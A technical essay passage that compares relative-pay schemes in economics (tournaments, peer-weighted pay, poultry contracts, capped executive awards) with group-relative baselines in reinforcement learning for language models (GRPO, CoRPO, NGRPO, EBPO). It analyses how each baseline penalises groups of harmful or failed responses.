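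A worker doesn't control a colleague's sales, but those sales can still help show whether the worker made an effort. If sales fell across the whole region, one person's bad month is weaker evidence of idleness. Fleckinger and colleagues show that the right pay scheme depends on how workers' results are correlated. If results tend to rise and fall together, a worker's pay should go down as colleagues do better. If they tend to move in opposite directions, it should go up. If they are unrelated, pay should depend only on the worker's own results.

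In 1983, Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey applied this reasoning to tournaments. In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, they liken competing in a tournament to facing a standard that is itself random, since it consists of the rivals' output. They compared the best tournament with the best contract that pays each worker for that worker's output alone. The workers are risk averse, and the common shock adds the same amount to everyone's output. They proved three results:

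- Without a common shock, individual contracts win. The employer can work out the average value of the prizes that each level of output would win in the tournament, and pay that instead. Workers have the same incentive but no longer bear their rivals' luck, so the employer can pay them less on average.
- If the common shock is spread widely enough, the tournament wins. A worker's own output then reveals so little about effort that the best individual contract is a flat wage with no incentive at all. The tournament works as before, because the shock cancels.
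- As the number of contestants grows, the tournament does as well as an employer who can observe the shock directly. In a very large group, a worker's rank reveals almost exactly what that worker produced apart from the shock.

A tournament also works without an estimate of how large the shocks tend to be. In *Prizes and incentives*, Nalebuff and Stiglitz say relative pay has the advantage of adjusting automatically when conditions change for everyone. Likewise, engineers using GRPO don't have to estimate in advance how hard each prompt is.

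### The best weight on the peer average

A tournament filters out the common shock completely, and a piece rate doesn't filter it at all. An employer can also choose something in between. Let worker i's pay be

a + b·(qᵢ − w·q̄₋ᵢ),

where qᵢ is the worker's output, q̄₋ᵢ is the average output of the other n − 1 workers, and w is the weight on that average. As in Lazear and Rosen's model, output is effort plus individual luck plus a common shock. One more unit of a worker's own output adds b to that worker's pay whatever w is, so w affects only the risk. With b = 1, the variance of pay is

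(1 − w)²·V_z + V_u + w²·V_u/(n − 1),

where V_z is the variance of the common shock and V_u the variance of individual luck. The first term is the part of the shock that still reaches the worker's pay, and the last is the luck of the colleagues. A higher w shrinks the first and enlarges the last. The variance is lowest where (1 − w)·V_z = w·V_u/(n − 1), which gives

w = V_z / (V_z + V_u/(n − 1)).

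The table works this out for a shock variance of 0.04 and an individual variance of 0.16.

| Workers | Best weight | Variance at best weight | Variance with no comparison (w = 0) | Variance with full comparison (w = 1) | Share of a common fall that reaches pay, at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.175 | 0.200 | 0.183 | 36% |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.162 | 0.200 | 0.163 | 6% |

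Full comparison is much worse than none with two workers, because luck makes one colleague's result a poor guide to the shared conditions, but it is better than none with more than five. Partial comparison beats both at every group size. Tsoulouhas (2010) likewise finds in *Hybrid Cardinal Tournaments* that employers always do better with partial insurance against common shocks than with full insurance or none.

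The last column shows how much of an absolute standard remains. If two workers both slack, each still loses 80% of what they would have lost under a piece rate. If 64 workers all slack, each loses only 6%. These figures result from making pay as free of noise as possible, not from a choice by the employer about how much to deter slacking. They fall as the colleagues' average becomes a better measure of the shock.

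The formula also assumes that the shock adds the same amount to output however hard people work. Magill and Quinzii (2004), in *Common Shocks and Relative Compensation Schemes*, show that without this assumption, colleagues' success can be a reason to pay a worker *more*. Suppose good conditions make effort more productive. When few colleagues succeed, effort probably made little difference, so a lone success was probably luck. When many succeed, a success is better evidence of effort and deserves a larger reward. GRPO instead gives its largest advantage to a lone success, even though a correct final answer to a very hard problem may be a lucky guess.

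### The same weight in a training baseline

Zeng and colleagues, whose baseline blends a prompt's average reward with the batch's, looked for the blend that comes closest to the policy's true average reward on each prompt:

baseline = (1 − λ) · (average of the other responses in the group) + λ · (average over the other prompts in the batch).

The best weight on the group's average turns out to be

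1 − λ = V_b / (V_b + V_w/(G − 1)),

where V_b is the variance of the true average reward between prompts and V_w is the typical variance of rewards within a prompt. (The exact λ is smaller by a factor of (N − 1)/N for a batch of N prompts, which makes little difference when N is 64.) This is the employer's formula with prompts in place of conditions and responses in place of workers. GRPO and RLOO put all the weight on the group's average. REINFORCE++, another method without a critic, puts it all on the batch average. Each is optimal only in an extreme case.

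In *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*, Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for a policy that plans the steps of an image generator. They assume each prompt's average reward is drawn from a normal distribution shared by all prompts, and use the best estimate of that average given the observed rewards. This estimate pulls each noisy group average toward the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula without needing to assume a normal distribution.

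The variances in the table above would fit a policy that passes a checker 72% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in pass rate between prompts. With groups of eight, the baseline gives 64% of its weight to the group average and 36% to the batch average. If all eight responses to a prompt fail, the baseline is about 0.26 and each response gets an advantage of −0.26. If all eight pass, each gets +0.10. GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero in both cases.

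Zeng and colleagues measured the noise directly. They sampled 128 responses per question to find the policy's true pass rate, then checked how far each baseline was from that rate when computed from only a few responses. They also compared the resulting gradients with one computed from 256 responses per question. They separately trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K five times with each of six baselines.

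| Responses per prompt | Reduction in baseline's squared error against RLOO | Reduction in gradient's squared error | GSM8K accuracy, shrinkage baseline | GSM8K accuracy, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.4% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 8.6% | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 5.7% | 58.9% | 58.3% |

The noise reduction shrinks as groups grow, as the formula predicts, and the accuracy gains are all below one percentage point. Larger models gained more in some settings. Compared with RLOO, accuracy rose by 2.3–5.5% in relative terms on mathematics and by 4.8–15.2% on logic puzzles. With a Bradley-Terry reward model instead of a checker, the trained model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 20.2% to 23.4%.

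They also varied how much the prompts differed in difficulty, using puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. When they mixed very easy puzzles with very hard ones, the weight on the batch average fell, as it should. The gain over RLOO was 3.1 points on that mixture and 5.4 points when the puzzles were similar in difficulty.

Han, Zhou and colleagues at Meta (2026) use a similar baseline in *EBPO*, pulling each group's average toward a running average of the policy's success over all of training. With an 8-billion-parameter model and eight responses per prompt, EBPO averaged 65.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.3% for GRPO. The gap is probably exaggerated, because GRPO scored 58.7% with only four responses per prompt and there is no obvious reason why more responses should hurt it. With 32 responses, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 62.9% to 62.4%.

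### Why the batch average is not a standard

Eight failures now get a negative advantage, but that advantage is still relative, measured against several hundred responses instead of eight. Because the two weights add up to one, if a judge's scores for every response in the batch went up by 1.85, the baseline would also go up by 1.85 and no advantage would change. If the policy complies with every harmful prompt in a batch and a checker gives every response 0, every advantage is zero again.

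The same limit applies to EBPO. Its software computes each advantage using the running average, then subtracts the batch's average advantage. Because the mixing weight is the same for every prompt, this subtraction replaces the running average with the current batch's average. Han and colleagues' proof that failed groups always produce a signal therefore excludes batches in which all the advantages are equal.

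The size of the penalty also depends little on the responses that receive it. In the example, eight harmful responses get −0.26 each when the policy passes 72% of the time across the batch. If it passed only 28% of the time, with the same variances, they would get −0.10 each. Adding easy arithmetic problems to the batch could therefore increase the penalty for the same harmful answer.

The penalty also doesn't change the expected update. Zeng and colleagues' method only makes that update less noisy, and they don't claim it does more.

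### A hard prompt or shared misconduct

Suppose a policy's average reward on a prompt is its reward on a typical prompt, minus one loss because the prompt is hard and another because the policy repeats some fault in every response. The group's average estimates the reward after both losses. A group of eight zeros could come from a math problem the policy can't solve or from a harmful request it always complies with. Sampling 64 responses instead of eight makes the estimate more precise but doesn't separate the two losses.

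The employer in the economic theory avoids this problem by assumption. Holmström points out that the best contract looks as if the employer were inferring effort from results, although in the model the employer already knows what effort the contract will lead workers to choose. If the employer knows that everyone is working as intended, a low average can only mean bad conditions, and the employer can safely filter it out. Developers can't assume that a policy in training is already behaving as intended, because they are training it to behave differently.

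The shrinkage formula has the same limitation, because engineers estimate V_b from the groups' averages. Suppose a policy always refuses 70% of the harmful prompts in its training set and always complies with the other 30%. The rewards don't vary within any prompt, so the formula puts all the weight on the group's average, which filters out every difference between prompts and makes every advantage zero. In their training runs, Zeng and colleagues found that the weight on the batch average fell as the policy became more deterministic. On harmful prompts, the small penalties for unanimous failure would therefore fade as the policy came to comply more consistently.

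Han and colleagues say their method distinguishes failure on a hard task from failure on an easy one. But within a batch, eight failures on an impossible problem get the same penalty as eight on a trivial one. They therefore suggest sorting the training data by topic or difficulty, so that each prompt is compared with similar ones. They measure difficulty by how often the original model succeeded. This makes sense for mathematics, but with harmful prompts it would rate as hardest the requests that the original model always accepted, group them together and give them the smallest penalties.

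Separating difficulty from misconduct requires evidence from outside the group. If much stronger models also fail on a problem, it is probably hard. If an older or smaller model routinely gives an acceptable reply to the same prompt, difficulty is a poor explanation for the group's failure.

### Why correctness and harm differ

Filtering seems better suited to correctness than to harm. This is an inference from the theory, because Zeng and colleagues tested their baseline on reasoning tasks and general preferences, not on harmful prompts.

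Mathematics problems vary greatly in difficulty, and a policy may be unable to solve some of them. A low average reward on such a problem mostly reflects the problem's difficulty. Subtracting that average lets training focus on what the policy can change, which is how often it makes each kind of attempt. The developer also loses little by ignoring a problem that the policy cannot yet solve.

Most harmful requests have an acceptable reply that any language model can write, such as a short refusal. If every response is harmful, the policy usually could have done better. In the employer's formula, this means that little of the variation between harmful prompts is a common shock, so the best weight on the group's average should be low. The developer can't infer this from the rewards and has to rely on their own judgment about the task.

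Even when a prompt makes good behavior harder, filtering out that difficulty may be a mistake. Holmström advises against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay. The executives don't control the price, but they decide how much to invest in response to it, and filtering would distort that decision. Similarly, when all eight responses comply with a cleverly disguised request for a dangerous recipe, the disguise explains why, but developers shouldn't excuse the failure because they want the policy to learn to recognize disguises.

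Some safety prompts are exceptions. A refusal is easy to write, but recognizing that a long technical task conceals an attack may take considerable skill. Refusing is the wrong answer to a legitimate medical question that merely sounds dangerous, and a careful, useful reply can be as hard to write as a proof. Such prompts vary a good deal in difficulty, and a policy that has to meet a fixed standard on all of them might learn to refuse whenever it is uncertain.

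### A judge that is biased on some topics

The best argument for filtering in safety training is that it removes some of the judge's bias. If a judge is too harsh or too lenient about everything on some topic, that bias shifts all the scores in a group equally, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

Fleckinger and colleagues analyze an employer with a lenient bias, who sometimes mistakes two failures for two successes. Under individual contracts, the employer then pays two unearned bonuses. A tournament has one prize, awarded by coin toss whether both workers fail or both succeed, so the mistake doesn't change what the employer pays. If workers who make an effort succeed half the time, independently of each other, the tournament is cheaper only when the employer misreads more than two-thirds of the double failures. The threshold is lower if the workers' results are positively correlated.

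A judge can also be too harsh. Suppose three answers to a question about drug interactions deserve scores of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.3, but the judge deducts 0.6 from any answer that discusses drugs. The scores become −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9. A fixed threshold of zero would reject all three, including the two good answers, and training against it would discourage the policy from discussing drugs. Subtracting the group's average gives +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5, the same result as with the correct scores.

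This only works if the bias affects every response equally. Suppose a fourth response declines to answer. It deserves a 0, but it escapes the deduction because it never mentions drugs. Its distance from the group's average would be −0.15 with correct scores, but it is +0.30 with the biased ones. That is the highest in the group, so the update teaches the policy to refuse a legitimate question. If the judge only gives pass or fail, a strict enough bias turns every score into 0, and the scores no longer distinguish better responses from worse ones.

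Engineers who suspect such a bias can have people label a sample of responses on each topic, estimate how far the judge's scores are off, and correct the scores before training. This takes more work than subtracting the group's average, and the estimate will be imperfect. But it removes only the judge's error, whereas subtracting the average also removes the penalty for any harm that all the responses share.

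## Relative pay in practice, and the floors and caps added to it

Employers who pay workers relative to one another have found that workers can hold back together without earning less, as the theory of joint slack predicts. Many of these contracts also contain an absolute term, such as a guaranteed minimum or a cap. Some of these terms protect the workers but do nothing to reduce joint slack.

### Pickers on a fruit farm

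The best-known field evidence comes from a British fruit farm that changed its pay scheme partway through a season. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, compared the same workers' productivity before and after the change. At first, a worker's hourly pay was

w · Kᵢ / K̄,

where w is a target wage, Kᵢ is the worker's own picking speed and K̄ is the average speed of everyone in the same field that day. The farm then switched to a piece rate, under which one worker's speed had no effect on anyone else's pay.

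Suppose 40 pickers each gather 5 kilograms an hour and the target wage is £5. If one of them speeds up to 6 kilograms, the average rises to 5.025 kilograms. The fast picker now earns £5.97, and each of the others loses about 2.5 pence. Those 39 losses add up to 97 pence, which is what the fast picker gained. If all 40 speed up to 6 kilograms, everyone still earns £5.

The average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates than under relative pay. Weaker personal incentives can't explain a gap that large, because a selfish picker in a field of 40 workers still keeps about 97% of the reward for working faster. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that workers under relative pay considered how their effort lowered the others' pay.

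Two further findings support this. Under relative pay, workers picked more slowly when their friends were in the same field, while under piece rates it made no difference who was there. Workers also held back only when they could see one another, and stopped doing so when picking a crop whose plants were tall enough to hide them. Someone who cared about the others' earnings would have held back there too, so Bandiera and colleagues rule out pure altruism. The pattern fits an unspoken agreement that each worker keeps because the others are watching.

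The farm switched everyone at once, so some other change during the season could account for part of the 50%. Such a change would less easily explain why the effect depended on friendship and plant height.

### Collusion in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment reported in *The effect of communication in incentive systems* (Harbring, 2006), two players each chose a costly level of effort, and the player who chose the higher level won a fixed prize. Players who could exchange e-mails beforehand chose only about a quarter as much effort as players who could not communicate. When the messages were more limited, players tended to cheat each other.

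In *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments*, Sutter and Strassmair (2007) ran a larger experiment with 408 students in Innsbruck. Two teams of three competed for ten rounds. Each player privately chose an effort from 0 to 100, and higher efforts cost more. A team's output was the sum of its members' efforts plus a random amount, and the team with the lower output paid the other 90 points. The table gives the average effort for each kind of electronic chat, next to the best effort for a player who cared equally about everyone they could message.

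| Who could exchange messages | Predicted effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Each player with one rival | 25 | 59.7 |
| All six players together | 75 | 75.8 |
| Own team or all six, as the player chose | 75–100 | 81.3 |
| Own team only | 100 | 89.3 |

Letting players chat privately with one rival had no effect. The two could agree to put in less effort, but neither could get their own teammates to do the same, and they used the chat mostly to complain about their teammates. A chat open to all six players lowered effort compared with a chat for teammates only, but effort was still higher than with no chat. Talking also stopped teammates from leaving the work to each other.

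Even in the open chat, collusion was inconsistent. Average effort came close to 75, the level that was best for the six players jointly, but the most common choice was 100. Proposals to take turns at winning did lower effort. When players could choose their audience, they talked to their own team in every round but to their rivals in only 46% of rounds, and some suggested lying to the other side.

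Relative pay can also discourage cooperation that an employer or teacher doesn't want. Marinakis, in *Tournaments and Piece Rates under Limited Liability, Liquidity Constraints and Peer Effects* (2008), graded one of two college classes partly against the class average on eight homework assignments. Students graded this way shared fewer answers, since helping a classmate hurt their own grade. They also put in less effort, which Marinakis had not expected. The study had only two classes, so some of the difference may come from the students rather than the grading.

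### Choosing a weak field

Someone paid relative to competitors can also earn more by choosing weaker ones. Dye (1992), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Project Selection*, applied this to managers who choose their own projects. Suppose a manager could earn the company $100 million in a business where competitors average $98 million, or $70 million in one where they average $50 million. If pay depends on the margin over competitors, the manager does better in the second business, where the margin is $20 million instead of $2 million, even though the company earns $30 million less.

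*Growth options and relative performance evaluation* summarizes the result as managers choosing the project at which they are *relatively* most talented over the one at which they are absolutely most talented. Dye's theory predicts that companies will use relative pay when their managers have very few or very many projects to choose from, and that the distortion is a problem in between. An absolute minimum helps only if it falls between what the two projects would earn. In the example, requiring the manager to earn at least $60 million would not change the manager's choice.

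In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, Gibbons and Murphy (1990) say the drawbacks of relative pay include encouraging people to sabotage their co-workers, collude with them to shirk, and apply for jobs where the co-workers are inept.

Companies that pay executives by comparison choose the comparison group themselves, so researchers can check how they choose. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set* (Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans, 2021) uses an algorithm to pick, for each company, the peers whose past share returns moved most closely with its own. It then measures how well those peers tracked the company over the next 36 months, the usual length of such a pay plan. The algorithm's groups explained 50.0% of the variation in returns and the companies' own groups explained 54.1%, so most companies seem to choose peers that filter out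 common shocks.

Some companies passed over a better peer group, and they tended to pick peers that were easier to beat, especially where shareholders had weaker control over management. Bloomfield and colleagues interpret this as using an incentive plan to disguise an increase in executives' pay.

### Poultry growers and guaranteed base pay

US chicken companies pay farmers to raise their birds, commonly through a tournament. The company supplies the chicks and feed, the grower supplies the barns and labor, and the company compares growers who deliver at about the same time. As in Ishiguro and Yasuda's fixed-budget scheme, each grower gets base pay, adjusted up or down by performance relative to the group's average, and the company's total bill stays the same.

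For example, suppose the base is 6 cents a pound, and the company adds or subtracts half the difference between the group's average cost and the grower's own. The third column shows the same contract with a rule against paying less than the base. In the last column, the company has lowered the base to make up for that rule.

| Grower's cost per pound | Ordinary tournament | No deductions, base of 6 cents | No deductions, base of 5.67 cents |
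|---|---|---|---|
| 48 cents | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.67 |
| 50 cents | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.67 |
| 52 cents | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.67 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 18 |

If a bad batch of feed, or equal neglect by all three growers, adds 5 cents to everyone's cost, no payment in the table changes, so the company bears the whole loss. Guaranteed base pay sets a minimum for pay but not for performance. It protects the grower who comes last, perhaps because of weak chicks, but doesn't protect the company when all three growers slack off. It also weakens the last grower's incentive to cut costs, since going from 52 cents to 51 would still leave that grower performing below average and on base pay.

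Marinakis shows why a minimum payment can favor tournaments over piece rates. Suppose every grower must get at least $60. Individual luck can reduce pay by up to $20, and under a piece rate, bad conditions can reduce it by another $30. The piece rate then has to offer $110 in normal times to guarantee the minimum. A tournament in a large group removes the effect of those conditions, so it needs to offer only $80. But the company then has to absorb the loss from bad conditions, and if that could bankrupt it, Marinakis finds that piece rates can be the better contract.

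In January 2025, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published a rule that would change these tournaments. Western Livestock Journal's *USDA delays poultry industry rule* (2026) explains that companies could still give bonuses but could no longer reduce a grower's pay because of a low ranking. USDA's *FAQs for Poultry Grower Payments Systems and Capital Improvement Systems* says regulators would also presume a violation if payments based on comparison exceeded 25% of a year's total payments to the growers in one complex, the group of farms that supplies a plant. Companies would also have to design fair comparisons and disclose more when they ask growers to invest in new equipment, but none of these requirements sets the level of base pay.

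The rule was due to take effect on July 1, 2026, but USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service postponed it to December 31, 2027, and is considering what to do with it. The agency cited the rule's cost and a request from Congress. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2026), about 2,700 of some 2,800 public comments opposed the delay, most of them form letters. An industry statement in The Fence Post's *APHIS delays poultry rule until 2027* says the rule would "effectively ban bonuses for the best chicken farmers". That is an overstatement, because bonuses could still make up a quarter of all payments.

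How growers would respond is uncertain. The agency says existing research on poultry tournaments doesn't cover how incentives change when deductions are eliminated and bonuses are limited. Cargill may provide some evidence, because a court-approved settlement already requires it to limit performance pay and stop reducing base pay.

### Executive awards capped after a loss

For a long time, executive pay showed little sign of the filtering that theory recommends. In *Relative Pay for Non-Relative Performance*, DeMarzo and Kaniel (2017) review studies, most of which found that chief executives' pay rose when other companies did well. Those studies inferred the pay rules from the amounts paid, a method that Bloomfield and colleagues consider unreliable. US companies have had to disclose more about their plans since 2006. In Bloomfield and colleagues' data, the share of chief executives with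 an explicit relative plan rose from 20% in 2006 to 55% in 2018.

Such a plan typically promises a target number of shares after three years and adjusts that number by the company's rank on total shareholder return, which is the change in share price plus dividends. Executives can therefore receive a large award even when their shareholders lost money, if shareholders in the other companies lost more. To limit this, many plans cap the award at the target number if the company's own return is negative.

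Suppose the target is 1,000 shares at a starting price of $100. The executive gets nothing for a rank below the 25th percentile, the target for a median rank and 2,000 shares for the 75th percentile or above. Leaving out dividends, the cap works as follows:

| Company's return | Percentile rank | Shares without cap | Shares with cap | Value with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 80th | 2,000 | 2,000 | $202,000 |
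| −1% | 80th | 2,000 | 1,000 | $99,000 |
| −40% | 80th | 2,000 | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| −40% | 50th | 1,000 | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| −40% | 20th | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The cap keeps shareholders from paying executives more than the target award for losing less than competitors. Executives can still receive the full target award without a gain, even if the company loses 40% along with the rest of its industry. They share in the loss when the market falls, because they can't earn extra shares and the shares they do get are worth less.

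A threshold of zero is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the peers, but it doesn't account for how hard a positive return was to achieve. It also makes pay jump at the threshold. In the example, two percentage points of return around zero are worth $103,000, so an executive close to the threshold near the end of the period has a strong reason to push the share price up enough to cross it. An executive well below the threshold gains no further shares by moving from the middle of the peer ranking to the top. These incentives follow from the arithmetic, but measuring how executives respond to them would require comparing capped plans with similar uncapped ones. Strategic Finance's *the effect of relative performance evaluations* reports a different side effect of relative pay in general, which is that companies compete more aggressively when they judge their managers against those of peer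 companies.

### Prizes that nobody may win

A contest can go further and withhold the prize. In 2004 the US defense research agency DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to finish a desert course of about 140 miles. The best entry got a little over seven miles, and DARPA kept the money. Awarding the prize would have meant paying for a result DARPA didn't want. A year later it doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a similar course, though we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger prize and how much from another year's work.

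Other sponsors set a specification and pay the first entrant to meet it. Sutter and Strassmair mention the "Golden Carrot" contest of the early 1990s, in which electric utilities offered $30 million to the first company to build a refrigerator that used less electricity and contained no chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

A minimum standard can remove the incentive for competitors to coast together. Suppose two entrants compete for $1 million. Serious work costs $300,000 and gives an entrant an 80% chance of meeting the minimum, while an entrant who coasts has no chance. If both entries qualify, each is equally likely to win. Without a minimum, each entrant can expect $500,000 if both coast, but only $200,000 after costs if both work. With the minimum, they earn nothing if both coast. If both work, each has a 48% chance of winning and can expect $180,000 after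 costs.

A minimum that is too high can deter everyone, though. If serious work gave only a 25% chance of meeting it, even an entrant with no rival would expect to lose $50,000. *A Model of Challenge Funds* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2021) models grant competitions and finds that stricter proof-of-concept requirements, such as a pilot project, can reduce how much applicants invest in their proposals, as can a larger budget.

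If a contest pays only when an entry is good enough, the entrants bear the common shock. When the task proves impossible, they all lose what they spent and the sponsor keeps the prize. A sponsor who judges the entries privately can also save money by declaring none of them good enough, a temptation that a fixed prize fund removes. A test that everyone can check, such as reaching the end of a course, largely prevents such false rejections.

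### Counterparts in training

All three contracts have a counterpart in group-relative training, though not always with the same effect. The table applies them to the four harmful responses from earlier, which scored between −0.95 and −0.90 on a scale where any score below zero was unacceptable.

| Rule | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.92 | −0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.39 | −0.28 | +0.28 | +1.39 |
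| Guaranteed base: no negative advantages | 0 | 0 | +0.28 | +1.39 |
| Cap: no positive advantage below the standard | −1.39 | −0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Withheld prize: no advantages unless one response passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guaranteed base makes the problem worse, because the update still promotes the least harmful responses but no longer pushes the others down. Withholding the prize is like discarding the group, as DAPO does when every answer is wrong. It works better on people than on a policy, because a contestant who loses money has a reason to change, while an advantage of zero leaves the policy as it was. The executive cap is the most useful of the three, because it stops the update from rewarding the smallest failure while still penalizing the larger ones. But it doesn't penalize the two least harmful responses, and penalizing them requires a baseline that doesn't fall below the standard.

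## Raising the baseline to a fixed standard, and what penalizing every response does

When the baseline is the group's average reward, the advantages always add up to zero, so a group of failures can't all get negative advantages. Three recent methods raise the baseline so that every failure in a group can get a negative advantage. This stops an update from directly rewarding the least bad failure. But a less harmful response can still gain probability on average, and the probability that the penalties remove goes mostly to whatever else the policy was already likely to write.

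### Three methods, two groups

The simplest change is to stop the baseline from falling below the standard. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, use the larger of the group's average and a fixed correctness threshold c:

baseline = max(c, mean(r₁, …, r_G)).

If the average is below the threshold c, the software compares every response with c. If the average is above c, the advantages are the same as in Dr. GRPO.

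*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an imaginary response with the highest possible reward to every group. The policy never writes this response. Its reward only affects the mean and standard deviation, which the usual formula then uses to calculate the real responses' advantages.

The third method drops the group's average. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) set the advantage to 2r − 1, which is +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. This "sign advantage", as they call it, is the same as subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result.

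The table applies all three to a group of eight wrong answers and to the earlier group with two correct answers and six wrong ones. Rewards are 1 or 0, and CoRPO's threshold is 0.5.

| Method | All eight wrong: each response | Two correct: each correct response | Two correct: each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| CoRPO | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| NGRPO | −0.35 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
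| Sign advantage | −1 | +1 | −1 |

(Nan and colleagues' examples use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives −0.33 for the eight wrong answers.) CoRPO and the sign advantage differ here only by a factor of two, but they differ by more than scale once most responses pass. If all eight are correct, CoRPO gives each an advantage of 0, while the sign advantage gives each +1.

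The methods also differ when scores are graded. In the group where three harmful responses scored −0.95 and a fourth scored −0.20, CoRPO with a standard of zero gives the fourth an advantage of −0.20. NGRPO adds an imaginary score of +1, which raises the mean only to −0.41, so the fourth response still gets a positive advantage of +0.28. Adding one imaginary success guarantees negative advantages for all failures only if their scores are equal.

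CoRPO instead needs to avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the harmful group that scored between −0.95 and −0.90, the threshold gives advantages in the same range. Dividing them by the group's standard deviation of 0.018 would turn them into penalties of 50 or more.

### CoRPO in training

Garg and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to judge pairs of solutions in which one was right and the other wrong. The model rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2, where higher numbers mean more confidence that it is correct. The reward depends on how far the correct solution's rating is ahead of the other:

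| Lead of the correct solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 to −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4, or an unusable answer | −2 |

A threshold of zero therefore separates right judgments from wrong ones. In one coding example, the first solution was correct and the second was wrong, but the model rated the first −1 and the second 1, so it received a reward of −1. The group's average reward was −1.125, as it would be if seven responses scored −1 and one scored −2. GRPO's baseline gave this wrong judgment an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO's gave it −1.

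In a representative batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses failed but still received a positive advantage. At the start of training, CoRPO used the group's average as the baseline for about 30% of samples and the threshold for the rest. By the end, it used the average for about 80%.

Garg and colleagues trained separate models on coding and mathematics and tested each on both. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts and the share of problems each model solved at least once in 16.

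| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO | Right at least once, GRPO | Right at least once, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject used for training and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that it teaches more transferable reasoning, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence. The mathematics test has 157 problems and the coding test has 196, so the gains in the last two columns are about two problems and one problem, respectively. The paper reports no repeated runs.

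The runs also provide little evidence about groups in which every response fails. Garg and colleagues used DAPO's filter, which discarded every group whose rewards were all equal. When eight responses all scored −1, CoRPO would have given each a penalty of −1, but the filter removed the group before the update.

### Why a milder harm can still gain

If CoRPO computed the baseline for each response from only the other responses, as RLOO does, the baseline would not depend on the response it applies to. By the baseline proof, the expected update would then be the same as under plain REINFORCE, even though every failure would get a negative advantage.

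CoRPO's actual baseline includes the response's own reward, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Let S be the total reward of the other G − 1 responses. A response with reward r then gets, on average, the advantage

f(r) = r − E[max(c, (r + S)/G)],

where E is the average over the other responses the policy might draw. Raising r by some amount raises the term inside E by at most 1/G of that amount, so f(r) goes up by at least 1 − 1/G of it. The expected change to option k's logit has the same form as before, with f in place of the reward:

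πₖ · (f(rₖ) − f̄),

where f̄ is the policy's average of f. Because f always increases with r, the update still favors higher-scoring responses over lower-scoring ones, including when both are unacceptable. In groups of eight, clipping the baseline can shrink the gap between two rewards by at most an eighth.

Groups of two are small enough to check exactly. Suppose a policy writes harmful response A 50% of the time (reward −1), milder response B 30% of the time (−0.2) and a refusal 20% of the time (+1), and the reward threshold is zero.

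| Pair | Chance | Baseline | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 25% | 0 | −1 and −1 |
| A and B | 30% | 0 | −1 and −0.2 |
| A and refusal | 20% | 0 | −1 and +1 |
| B and B | 9% | 0 | −0.2 and −0.2 |
| B and refusal | 12% | 0.4 | −0.6 and +0.6 |
| Refusal and refusal | 4% | 1 | 0 and 0 |

B has a negative advantage in every row, averaging −0.28, compared with −1 for A and +0.68 for the refusal. The policy's average is −0.448, so the expected changes to the logits are −0.276 for A, +0.050 for B and +0.226 for the refusal. B still gains probability because it picks up part of what A loses.

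In the earlier three-option example, where only 0.1% of responses were refusals, CoRPO changes almost nothing. A group of eight almost never has an average reward above zero, so the baseline is effectively always zero and the expected update is the same as under plain REINFORCE, which favored B.

As before, the preference for B disappears only if A and B get the same reward. The sign advantage ensures this because it uses pass-or-fail rewards, but the model then can't learn from differences between failures.

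### What the sign advantage adds

With pass-or-fail rewards, penalizing all-wrong groups does push the policy toward correct answers. Let p be the chance that a response is correct and q = 1 − p the chance that it is wrong. All G responses are wrong with probability q^G. In such a group, the average gradient of the responses' log-probabilities is ∇ log q, or ∇q/q. Each response has an advantage of −1, so the all-wrong groups contribute on average

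−q^G · ∇q/q = q^(G−1) · ∇p,

which is a step toward a higher p. Nie and colleagues prove this and point out that it also raises the chance of at least one success in G attempts.

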